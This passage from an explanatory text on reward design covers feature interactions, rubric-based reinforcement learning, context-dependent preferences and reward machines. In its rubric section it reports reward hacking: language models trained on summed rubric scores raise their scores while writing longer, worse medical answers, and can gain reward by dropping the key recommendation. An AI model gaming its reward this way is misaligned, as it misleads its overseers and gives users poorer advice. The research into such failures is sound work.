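where each Z is one group. Someone whose breakfast consists of tea and buttered toast might have the utility bh + tm, where t stands for toast and m for butter. Tea bags interact with water and toast interacts with butter, but it does not matter to this person whether the tea and the toast arrive on the same mornings.

If only three pairs among the 20 features interact, the reward needs 23 weights, compared with 210 if every pair is included. The number can grow quickly with group size, since a group of m yes-or-no features can need up to 2^m − 1 weights of its own.

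To find the groups, a designer can take two attributes at a time, hold all the others fixed, and ask whether the person cares how the two are combined. If so, the designer draws a line between them. Bacchus and Grove prove that utility needs at most one term for each set of attributes that are all connected to one another, counting only sets that aren't part of a larger such set. The drawing can suggest a more complex utility function than necessary, because three attributes that interact only in pairs form the same triangle as three that matter only as a trio.

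With the products for each group in the feature list, the reward is linear again. Some learning algorithms search for such conjunctions themselves.

### Adding up a checklist

Language model developers use the same kind of weighted sum to train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as medical advice. They write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer, and a second language model scores answers on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe summing or averaging as the default. The designer sets the weights directly instead of inferring them from someone's behaviour, but a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another,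 as in a learned linear reward.

An alternative is to give the judge the whole checklist and ask for one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation and calls the sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports direct evidence that models trained on a sum get worse at what matters most while their scores on the training criteria rise. The experiments scored medical answers from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training the smaller model on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In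 reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case.

A language model assigned the scores on both measures, so these are not clinical findings. But two judge models that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in about 66 and 94 per cent of comparisons.

The reason was visible in the reward before any training. In answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about as much as the deletion. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key recommendation and adding a few medical terms.

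The next experiment kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them by phase of a consultation, and an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. A fuller version, called ProRubric, also rewrote each group as a single description with a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit under a condition such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward used in training (smaller model, medicine) | Appropriateness | Coverage |
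|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

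Grouping criteria changes how much a model gains from improving on one of them. Suppose a model makes the correct decision about urgency 20 per cent of the time and includes a reminder to drink water 50 per cent of the time. If each earns half a point, raising either probability by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the expected reward, so improving the easier one is worth just as much. If the two are grouped, so that a single point requires both, and they are independent, the same increase adds 0.05 for the decision but only 0.02 for the reminder.

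The all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and new weights recovered none of it. However, an overall score and partial credit within groups did about as well as ProRubric's strict rule. The results therefore count against adding up separately judged criteria, but they do not show that the strict rule is the best replacement. When ProRubric put all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches that the training algorithm compares, which gave the model little to learn from.

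Most of the loss remained under every rule. One reason is that ProRubric still adds up its groups, so longer answers still score higher. Answers after ProRubric training averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Training on a sum reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points.

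*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation for a similar reversal. Rubrics reward completeness more directly than they penalise wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance, so a model can satisfy the rubric and still write a worse answer. This explanation attributes the problem to missing features, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to missing combinations. Both are probably partly right. Regrouping the same criteria helped, so combinations matter, but two thirds of the loss remained, and no medical criterion penalised needless material.

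### Large weights, vetoes and gates

The simplest way to prioritize an essential criterion is to give it a large weight. If ten optional criteria are worth 1 point each, a weight of 11 ensures that an answer that fails the essential criterion never outscores one that meets it. But an answer that fails the essential criterion still earns points for meeting optional ones, so a model that seldom meets the essential criterion can raise its reward by meeting more of the optional ones.

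The protection also depends on the judge. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that do not. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gain. If the gain on the essential criterion is half the gain on the others, a weight of 11 acts like 5.5, and six optional items outweigh it. Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains does not reliably fix this. With one judge model, it reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors.

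Several recent systems use a veto instead. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against gaming the rubric. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional. The reward is zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise it is the weighted sum. Their system beat training on final-answer checks by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 visual benchmarks, but it also changed what the judge could see and how it scored, so the gain may not come from the veto.

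Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested gates separately. Their concern is credit without its prerequisite, such as points for using evidence when the facts are wrong. They drew a graph of which criteria depend on which and compared three rules on medical, writing and legal tasks. The plain sum ignores the graph. Hard gating cancels a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails. Their own rule, GEAR, only reduces the credit, by multiplying the criterion's score p by

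q + (1 − q)λ

for each prerequisite. Here q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it does not. For a strong prerequisite λ is 0.2. A criterion with a score of 0.9 and a prerequisite at 0.3 then counts as 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. This is a generalised additive reward, since each term depends on one criterion and the criteria it relies on.

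With a Qwen model, the average score was 66.4 for the sum, 64.0 for hard gating and 72.6 for GEAR. The order was the same with a Llama model. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating discards deserved credit when the judge makes mistakes. In a set of human-labelled cases, hard gating preserved 23 per cent of the credit whose prerequisites were met, while GEAR preserved 65 per cent. This may also explain why the all-or-nothing groups in the medical experiment did better than the sum. In that experiment the judge gave one verdict for a whole group, whereas a hard gate combines separate verdicts, so a single error about a prerequisite can cancel several correct verdicts.

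Lv and colleagues also tried keeping the weighted sum but rewriting each dependent criterion to state its own prerequisite. In a linear reward, this means replacing a feature with a conjunction. Averaged over both models, the change raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, more than halfway to GEAR's 73.3.

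## What goes wrong when a preference reverses with context?

A driver prefers to go fast on an open road but slowly past a school, so no single weight on speed is right in both places. A learner's errors depend on the data it learns from, and the remedy depends on whether it can observe the context.

### Context as an interaction

Write c for the context and let the weights depend on it:

R = w(c)·φ(s)

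In the driver's case, let v be 1 when the car goes fast and 0 when it goes slowly, and let c be 1 near a school and 0 on an open road. Driving fast is worth 1 on an open road and −3 near a school, while driving slowly is worth 0 anywhere. The weight on speed is then w(c) = 1 − 4c, and multiplying out gives

R = (1 − 4c)v = v − 4cv

A weight that depends on context is therefore the same as a fixed weight on the product of context and feature. The interaction test used for the tea drinker gives −3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −4, which is the weight on that product.

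As with the household robot and the child, adding c as a separate feature does not change the choice of speed, because c adds the same amount to the reward at both speeds. The feature differences for the driver's two preferences are (1,0) and (−1,0), which form a certificate of infeasibility.

The extra weight can do harm if the car also chooses its route. Suppose a learner fits weights on v and c, plus a constant, by least squares, and the data contain both speeds equally often in each setting. Being near a school lowers the reward by 4 for a fast car and doesn't change it for a slow one, so the weight on c is the average, −2. The car will then take a detour that lowers the reward by up to 2 points to avoid driving slowly past a school, even though the driver doesn't mind driving slowly past one.

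### Two learners and two wrong policies

Suppose speed is the only feature and a share q of situations is near a school. A learner with one weight makes the same choice everywhere. Always driving fast earns (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q per situation, and always driving slowly earns 0. The driver adapts to the setting and earns 1 − q.

One learner receives reward labels for both speeds in every situation. Its best-fitting weight is the average reward for driving fast, which is 1 − 4q. A second learner sees only what the driver chooses, and uses the common logistic model, in which the driver goes fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If the driver goes fast in 70 per cent of situations, the best-fitting weight is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The results at q = 0.3 are:

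| | Weight on speed | Choice | Average reward per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | 1 on open road, −3 near a school | Adapts to the setting | 0.7 |
| Fit to reward labels | −0.2 | Always slow | 0 |
| Fit to the driver's choices | 0.85 | Always fast | −0.2 |

The fit to reward labels leads to driving slowly everywhere, which is the better of the two uniform choices and so the best this model can do. The fit to the driver's choices leads to driving fast everywhere, which is worse. Demonstrations show how often the driver makes a choice, but not how much reward depends on it. If driving fast near a school were worth −300 instead of −3, the driver would behave the same way and the second learner would still find a weight of 0.85. Its policy would then earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 300 = −89.3 per situation.

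Copying the driver's frequencies instead of maximising the learned reward hardly helps. A car that goes fast in a random 70 per cent of situations matches the driver's feature expectation for speed exactly, and earns 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14.

The two learners disagree only when q is between 1/4 and 1/2. Below that range both drive fast, and above it both drive slowly. But even a learner with reward labels finds a weight that depends as much on the roads in its data as on the driver's preferences. At q = 0.1 the weight is 0.6, and driving fast everywhere earns an average of 0.6 per situation. In a town where half the situations are near schools, the same policy earns an average of −1.

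When the product cv is one of the features, both learners choose the right speed in each setting. The size of the stakes no longer matters for this choice, because a single weight no longer has to cover both settings. It would still matter for other decisions, such as how long a detour is worth taking to drive fast.

### When the state records the context

If the learner can observe the context, it has to learn how the weights depend on that context. *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs* (2024) distinguishes two ways of writing such a reward, either with fixed weights and features that vary with the context, or with fixed features and weights that vary with the context.

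Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, let the weights vary. Their motivating case is medicine, where a patient's age and weight affect which treatment is best. They describe the context by a vector c of d numbers and, in their theoretical analysis, assume that the weights are linear in it:

R(s) = cᵀWφ(s)

Here W is a table with one row per context variable and one column per feature. The reward is a weighted sum of all the products of a context variable and a feature, so it is linear again, with d × k weights instead of k. For the driver, c is (1,0) on an open road and (0,1) near a school, and the single column of W holds 1 and −3. A learner can apply W to contexts it has never seen. A street that counts as three quarters open road and one quarter school gets a weight of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. The driver may not want that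 weight, because the calculation assumes that weights change linearly between contexts.

To learn W, the algorithm repeatedly takes a context, computes the best policy under the current W and compares its feature expectations with the expert's. It then changes W to favour the features that the expert collects more of than the policy does in that context. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that the algorithm's loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In one version, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

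A designer could instead make the context part of the state and use an ordinary learner. This requires a finite list of contexts, and 1,000 patient types would multiply the number of states by 1,000. Belogolovsky and colleagues avoid the larger planning problem by planning for one context at a time, which works because a patient's context stays the same throughout treatment. A car's context changes as it passes from open road to a school and back, so its planner has to include the context in the state.

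Sometimes the state contains everything relevant, but the learner doesn't know which states belong to which context. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) deals with agents whose order of priorities depends on context, such as safety first near a school and speed first elsewhere. Its method uses Bayes' rule to infer each state's context from a limited number of expert demonstrations, but assumes the agent already knows everything else about the problem, including the priorities in each context.

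None of this helps if the demonstrations leave out a context. If the driver never passes a school, the data provide no information about the weight on cv. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out that people may also under-emphasise a feature because it is physically difficult to demonstrate or because they have too much else to think about. They propose that the robot ask for explanations about the features that the demonstrations leave unclear.

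### Learning how context changes a feature

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, let the features vary with the context. In their opening example, a robot arm in a kitchen can pass straight over a stove that is off, but should keep some distance from one that is heating up and a greater distance from one that is on high. They argue that the person's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, and only the importance of distance from the stove changes.

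A fixed weight can fail even when context changes only how much a feature matters. Suppose that going round the stove lowers the reward by 0.2 because it takes longer, and that keeping clear of the stove adds 1 when it is hot and nothing when it is off. The person wants the detour only when the stove is hot, but a fixed weight on distance from the stove gives the same decision in both cases.

Their method adds a step between the features and the weights. A small neural network takes a base feature φᵢ, such as the distance to the stove, together with the whole state, and returns a calibrated feature φ′ᵢ between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

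R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + … + θ_Mφ′_M(s)

With the stove off, an ideal calibrated distance has the same value everywhere in the kitchen, so distance has no effect on the reward. The weights θ are the same in every context. The form can also express a full reversal. If calibrated speed is 1 for driving fast on an open road, 0.75 for driving slowly and 0 for driving fast near a school, a weight of 4 gives the driver's reward plus a constant of 3.

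When a person says which of two states they prefer, the answer reflects both how important each feature is and how the context affects it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore ask about one feature at a time. A contextual feature query shows the person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects a feature such as the distance to the stove. The person can also answer that the states are equal. If the stove is off and the arm is near it in one state and far away in the other, "equal" means that distance is irrelevant in this context. The network learns from these answers through the same kind of logistic model as before, with φ′ᵢ in place of the reward. The person then compares whole states, and these comparisons determine θ.

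In the simulated tests, a robot arm carried a block of variable weight, a cup of variable fullness or a utensil of variable sharpness. Each setting had three features and two context variables, one of which was always the heat of the stove. The state consisted of 23 numbers, and nothing in the learner's input marked which were the context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measured how often the learned reward ranked pairs of states correctly, averaged over ten test rewards and six random seeds. They compared their method with multi-task learners, which train one network on the preferences for up to 50 tasks and then adapt it to a new task.

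| Features affected by context | Best multi-task learner, 5 queries | Calibrated features, 5 queries | Best multi-task learner, 10 queries | Calibrated features, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove distance only (block) | 65.3% | 80.2% | 69.8% | 84.1% |
| All three (block) | 74.2% | 80.8% | 77.3% | 84.8% |
| All three (cup) | 71.4% | 80.7% | 72.6% | 82.4% |
| All three (utensil) | 75.4% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 82.3% |

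The largest gain at five queries is in the first row. Overall, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report reaching the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries. This comparison excludes earlier training, in which both methods used 100 queries when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three.

These results do not show how badly a plain linear reward fails, because the multi-task learners use neural networks that receive the whole state and can therefore represent interactions. The comparison shows how much faster a learner improves when people answer questions about the context directly. The tests also suited the method, since the true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features and the simulated people answered according to the logistic model. In the simulated preferences, context changed how much a feature mattered but never turned a good feature into a bad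 one.

The study with people comes closer to a comparison with a fixed feature. Twelve participants each answered 100 queries about the robot's distance from a person and 100 about its distance from the stove. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature on a scale from 4 to 28. The base feature, which ignores context, averaged 12.3. Calibrated features averaged 19.4 after 25 queries, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so most of the improvement came from the first 25 queries. But the instructions had told participants to teach the robot how context should affect the distance, which probably lowered their ratings of the base feature. Participants also judged pictures of the feature's values, not a robot's behaviour.

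Their preferences varied more than the simple stove example suggests. Seven of the twelve said only that they wanted the hand further from a hotter stove, and the other five each described a different preference. One wanted the hand to stay outside a circle around the stove and didn't say that heat should change this. A designer who writes one product feature for everybody would misrepresent what some of these people want.

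With continuous context variables, the method's learned features sometimes stayed relevant when they should not have, such as when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to using random pairs of states, which can miss important regions. They did not see the problem in the user study, where each context variable had only a few values.

### When the learner cannot see the context

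A car without a map of schools cannot compute cv, whatever method it uses to fit weights. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context, because it affects people's answers but is not an input to the model. The identity of the person answering is a common example, because language model developers usually pool comparisons from many people.

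Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on their comparisons therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer users a great deal. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 0.1 from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 2. Showing it produces an average gain of 0.32, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out.

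They prove that the two kinds of fit in the school example differ in this way in general. With enough data, least squares on reward labels recovers each option's average utility over the hidden contexts. A logistic fit to choices between random pairs, with a separate score for each option, ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others, on average. Driving fast beats driving slowly in 70 per cent of situations, so the logistic fit ranks it higher, although its average reward is lower.

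The ranking can also depend on which other options appear in the data. Suppose the comparisons include crawling, worth −0.5 everywhere, and stopping, worth −1 everywhere. Driving fast beats each of the other three options 70 per cent of the time, so its win rates add up to 2.1. Driving slowly beats driving fast 30 per cent of the time and always beats the other two, so its win rates add up to 2.3. Driving slowly now ranks first, even though the driver's preferences between the original two options have not changed.

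Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range can indicate that a hidden variable is affecting the answers, and a cautious system can avoid options with a wide range. The method cannot recover how much is at stake, because a driver for whom speeding near a school is worth −3 still makes the same comparisons as one for whom it is worth −300.

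*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) also objects that averaging over the hidden variable ignores that the same person gives many answers and that their circumstances persist from one answer to the next. If the data record who answered, the person can serve as the context. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does this with one set of reward features for everyone and separate weights for each user. This fits people who disagree with one another, but to fit a single driver whose preference reverses near schools, the model still needs a feature for the school.

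### When the preference depends on what is on offer

Sometimes the context is the set of available options. A guest might take a slice of cake when several are left but decline the last one. The possible outcomes, a slice or an empty plate, are the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on the outcome would have to rank the slice both above and below the empty plate.

*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) tested whether shoppers behave similarly. People read descriptions of five microwave ovens and then chose from a smaller set. One group of 60 chose between an Emerson and a larger Panasonic, both at 35 per cent off. Another group of 60 could also choose a still larger Panasonic at 10 per cent off.

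| Oven | Share choosing it from two ovens | Share choosing it from three ovens |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic, 35% off | 43% | 60% |
| Larger Panasonic, 10% off | not offered | 13% |

If each person gave every oven a fixed value and chose the one they valued most, adding an oven could take buyers away from the discounted Panasonic but could not add any. Simonson and Tversky note that most models of random choice make the same prediction, so ordinary noise in people's choices does not explain the increase. The second group also learned nothing new from the third oven, because both groups had already seen all five ovens.

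A person might prefer the Emerson when there are two ovens and the discounted Panasonic when there are three. If the features describe only the ovens themselves, the preferred oven's features minus the other's are d in the first case and −d in the second, so no set of weights can fit both choices. A neural network that scores each oven separately has the same problem. In *Context-Dependent Preferences*, Tversky and Simonson (1993) propose a two-part model of such reversals. One part lets the weights on an option's attributes depend on the background context, and the other compares each option with the others in the set.

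A reward function can represent such preferences if the state records which options were available and the reward depends on the action taken. The designer can then add a feature for choosing the discounted Panasonic when the larger one is available. But ten ovens can form 1,023 sets, so learning a separate reward for every oven in every set would take a lot of data.

It is also less clear that a robot should learn these preferences. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports that several effects of this kind, including the attraction effect, have failed to replicate, and that researchers disagree about when such effects apply. In the attraction effect, an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

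The oven result was only just significant, on a one-sided test. A designer might reasonably treat the shopper's switch as a mistake to correct and the guest's restraint as a preference to respect, but cannot tell mistakes from preferences by looking at choices alone.

Simonson and Tversky also found that earlier offers can affect a choice. They asked people to choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact disks. In the final choices, a coupon cost $10 in cash. The gift with more cash was chosen by 73 per cent of people whose earlier choices had priced a coupon at $5, and by 47 per cent of those who had seen a price of $15. Both groups had the same final options, so a reward could reflect this difference only if it included a record of the earlier offers.

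## Why can state features not express the order of subtasks?

A robot has to collect a parcel from a pickup point and leave it at a drop-off point. If it goes to the drop-off point first and then to the pickup point, it has visited both places but delivered nothing. No reward based only on the robot's position can express the preference for visiting the pickup point first, whether or not that reward is a weighted sum of features.

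### The same moves in a different order

The robot is on a line of four cells, numbered −2, −1, 0 and 1. It starts at 0, the pickup point A is at −2, and the drop-off point B is at 1. Feature a is 1 when the robot is at A, and feature b is 1 when it is at B. The owner values reaching B after A at 1 and everything else at 0.

Without discounting, the value of a run under a linear reward is

w·φ(s₀) + w·φ(s₁) + w·φ(s₂) + … = w·(φ(s₀) + φ(s₁) + φ(s₂) + …)

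The sum in brackets is the run's feature total, which does not depend on the order of its terms. "A then B" and "B then A" both total (1,1), so they receive the same total reward under any weights.

Adding more features of position does not let the reward express order. Suppose the robot returns to the start after each stop. The trip to A and back takes four moves, and the trip to B and back takes two. Whichever trip comes first, the robot makes the same six moves, so any reward that depends only on the current cell, the action and the next cell gives both orders the same total.

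### What discounting changes

Discounting makes the time of each visit matter, so the two orders no longer have to tie. The results for γ = 0.9, with a run that ends at the second stop, are:

| Order | Reaches A | Reaches B | Score with equal weights of 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Step 2 | Step 5 | 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 1.400 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 |
| B, then A | Step 4 | Step 1 | 0.9⁴ + 0.9 = 1.556 | 0 |

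With equal weights, the robot goes to B first because B is nearer. The expected value difference is 0.590, which is all the value available in the task.

A larger weight on A can correct the order. Going to A first scores higher if

0.81w_A + 0.590w_B > 0.656w_A + 0.9w_B

which requires w_A to be more than about 2.01 times w_B. This ratio depends on the building, although the owner's preference is the same everywhere. If the robot starts between the two points, i steps from A and j steps from B, the ratio has to exceed

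γ^j(1 − γ^(2i)) / (γ^i(1 − γ^(2j)))

| Steps to A | Steps to B | A must outweigh B by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.9 |

A learner trained in the first building might learn a ratio of 3, which gives the right order in the first three buildings but the wrong one in the fourth. In the third building, even equal weights give the right order, but only because the pickup point is nearer.

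### Rewards that pay on every visit

So far each run has visited each stop once and then ended, which favours the linear reward. Normally the robot receives a state's reward on every step it spends there. Suppose the weights are 2.1 on A and 1 on B, the run never ends, and the robot may stand still. Visiting A and then standing at B forever earns 2.1 × 0.81 + 0.590/(1 − 0.9), or about 7.6. Standing at A forever earns 2.1 × 0.81/(1 − 0.9), or about 17.0, so the robot never goes to B.

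Changing the weights does not solve this. Visiting A and then standing at B beats standing at A only if w_A is less than 0.81w_B, and it beats going straight to B only if w_A is more than 3.82w_B. No positive weights meet both conditions. They can be met if both weights are negative, but then the robot does best to stay at the start.

Forcing the robot to keep moving does not help either. Let X be the discounted reward from one trip to A and back, counted from the start of the trip, and let Y be the same for B. Going to A first is worth X + γ⁴Y, and going to B first is worth Y + γ²X. The first is larger exactly when

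X/(1 − γ⁴) > Y/(1 − γ²)

The left-hand side is the value of repeating the trip to A forever, and the right-hand side is the value of repeating the trip to B forever. The value of alternating between the trips is a weighted average of the two. So if a Markov reward on position makes starting with A better, it also makes repeatedly returning to A better than ever delivering a parcel. No Markov reward expresses this task, just as none expresses the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

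A designer could pay for only the first visit to each stop, but whether a visit is the first depends on the robot's history.

The policy also needs more information than the robot's position. The robot has to go left from cell 0 before the pickup and right from it afterwards, but a deterministic policy that sees only the position must go the same way every time. A randomised policy can sometimes deliver by chance. If the run ends when the robot reaches B, the best such policy goes left about 70 per cent of the time at cell 0 and half the time at cell −1. Its expected true value is about 0.139, less than a quarter of the 0.590 that a robot with memory gets.

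### Reward machines

A non-Markovian reward depends on earlier events as well as the current step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) with the first study of such rewards. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine as a way to write these rewards down.

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton, meaning a device with a fixed number of memory settings, or nodes. It has these parts:

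- a finite set of nodes, including a starting node;
- a set of events, with a labelling function that gives the event for each state of the environment;
- a transition rule, which gives the next node for each combination of node and event;
- a reward rule, which gives a reward for each combination of node and event.

The delivery task needs two nodes, so one bit m is enough. It is 0 at the start and becomes 1 when the robot picks up a parcel. The machine resets the bit after each delivery so that the robot can make another.

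| m before the step | Robot enters | m after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 1 |

In any other cell, the bit stays the same and the reward is 0.

The designer then treats the pair of position and node as the state. The reward depends only on this pair and the robot's next move, so it is Markov again. The four cells become eight states, and an ordinary planning algorithm finds the correct policy, which is to go left when m is 0 and right when m is 1.

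A clock would be a poor substitute for the bit. It would distinguish the two runs in the earlier example, because the robot reaches B at step 5 in one and at step 1 in the other. But a reward for reaching B at step 5 would also go to a robot that waited first and arrived with nothing to deliver.

The reward in the table is m × b, a conjunction like the tea drinker's, so remembering the pickup is not enough to make the reward linear. The features must include that product. A positive weight on m alone would reward the robot on every step it carried the parcel, giving it a reason not to deliver.

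The same construction works for any reward machine. It uses one indicator for each combination of node and event, weighted by the reward for that combination, so a machine with n nodes and k events gives a linear reward with n × k weights. In the four-room patrol, a common test task, the agent must visit rooms A, B, C and D in order. Its machine has four nodes and four events, and only one of the 16 weights is nonzero.

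### Other preferences about the past

One bit is also enough for several other common instructions. Let k be 1 when the robot enters the kitchen.

| Preference | What the bit m records | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first visit to A counts | The robot has visited A | a − m × a |
| Never enter the kitchen after the bin store | The robot has visited the bin store | −m × k |
| Alternate between A and B, starting with A | The last stop was A | a − m × a + m × b |

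Each reward contains a product of the bit and a location, so none of them is linear in the separate features.

Longer tasks require more nodes. In Corazza and colleagues' example, a miner has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market without stepping into a trap. The reward at the market is 1 for gold, 1.1 for platinum and 0 for ore found without equipment. The same market cell can therefore give three different rewards, and the machine needs five nodes to distinguish them.

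The number of nodes grows especially fast when a task allows several orders. A machine that requires visits to ten checkpoints in any order has to track which of the 1,024 possible sets of checkpoints the agent has visited. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of nodes by allowing transitions such as "all yellow checkpoints visited". Its machine also keeps a list of the events since it entered its current node, so the list stores some of the information that the nodes would otherwise store.

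A finite-state machine cannot keep an unlimited count, so it can check that a porter has returned as many trolleys as he has taken only if there is a limit on how many he can have out at once.

Sometimes the designer can add a sensor instead of a memory. If the robot can detect that it is carrying a parcel, the state already contains the bit. It can be hard to tell from behaviour which remedy is needed, because an agent that cannot see its whole situation also needs to use its past. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines* (2025) notes that identical observations may then require different actions depending on what happened earlier. If the nurse wants the hospital robot to have stopped at the pharmacy but the stop leaves no physical trace, a sensor will not help, and the robot needs a record of the visit.

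### Inferring the machine from behaviour

Much of the work on learning reward machines assumes that the learner receives the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, for example, shows that an agent can learn a reward machine from its own experience. Inverse reinforcement learning is harder, because the learner sees neither the rewards nor the expert's memory.

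Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, show that actions can reveal both. Their method takes as input the environment's dynamics, the event that belongs to each state, and the probability of the expert taking each action in each state after each sequence of events up to some length. They assume that the expert is optimal for an objective that rewards some randomness, so the expert is more likely to take better actions but might take any action.

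The method relies on the inference that if the expert behaves differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the delivery example, the robot tends to go left from cell 0 at the start and right from the same cell after visiting A. A machine with one node cannot produce both behaviours, so the robot's machine must have at least two nodes.

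The algorithm works as follows:

1. List every pair of histories after which the expert acts differently in the same state.
2. Ask a SAT solver, a program that searches for settings of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a set of constraints, for a one-node machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes.
3. If there is none, add a node and try again until the solver finds a machine.
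4. Combine the machine with the environment, and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find the reward for each combination of node and event.

The last step uses features to make the reward depend only on the node and the event, so the problem is linear in the indicators described above.

Suppose the environment has S states and the machine has at most u nodes. Shehab and colleagues prove that the expert's action probabilities after event sequences of length up to S × u² are enough to learn a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. This means that both machines lead to the same action probabilities after every possible history in that environment. For the delivery line, the maximum length needed is 4 × 2² = 16.

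In tests of the patrol task on a grid of 16 cells, the algorithm found the right machine from sequences of length 6, far below the bound of 256. It returned six solutions, which differed only in the names of the nodes. The number of history pairs fell from 168,341 to 7,264 under the assumption that repeating an event does not move the machine on again. In a smaller grid with a hallway between the rooms, the algorithm used sequences of length 9, because the agent has to pass through the hallway before each new room. The algorithm also recovered a task in which a robot stacks three blocks in three arrangements in a set order.

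The robot's behaviour did not always identify a single machine. In another block task, the robot has to build arrangement a and then b without passing through arrangement d. Success earns a reward of 1 on every later step, while passing through d earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts completely at random. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour, and a three-node machine fitted it too.

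A learned reward may not work in a new environment, because policy-equivalence guarantees the same behaviour only in the environment where the learner observed the expert. Two reward machines can lead to the same behaviour there because some sequence of events never occurs, but to different behaviour in a building where it does.

The assumption that the learner knows the expert's exact probabilities is also strong. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the results to demonstrations from an optimal policy and adds tests with a robotic arm moving in a continuous space and with data from real mice.

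Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) had already inferred reward machines directly from expert behaviour in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* when the earlier version presented its method as the first known to solve the problem without observing rewards or nodes. They compute how probable each machine is given the behaviour and use a randomised search to look for the most probable one. The later work's more distinctive contribution is probably its proof of how much history is enough.

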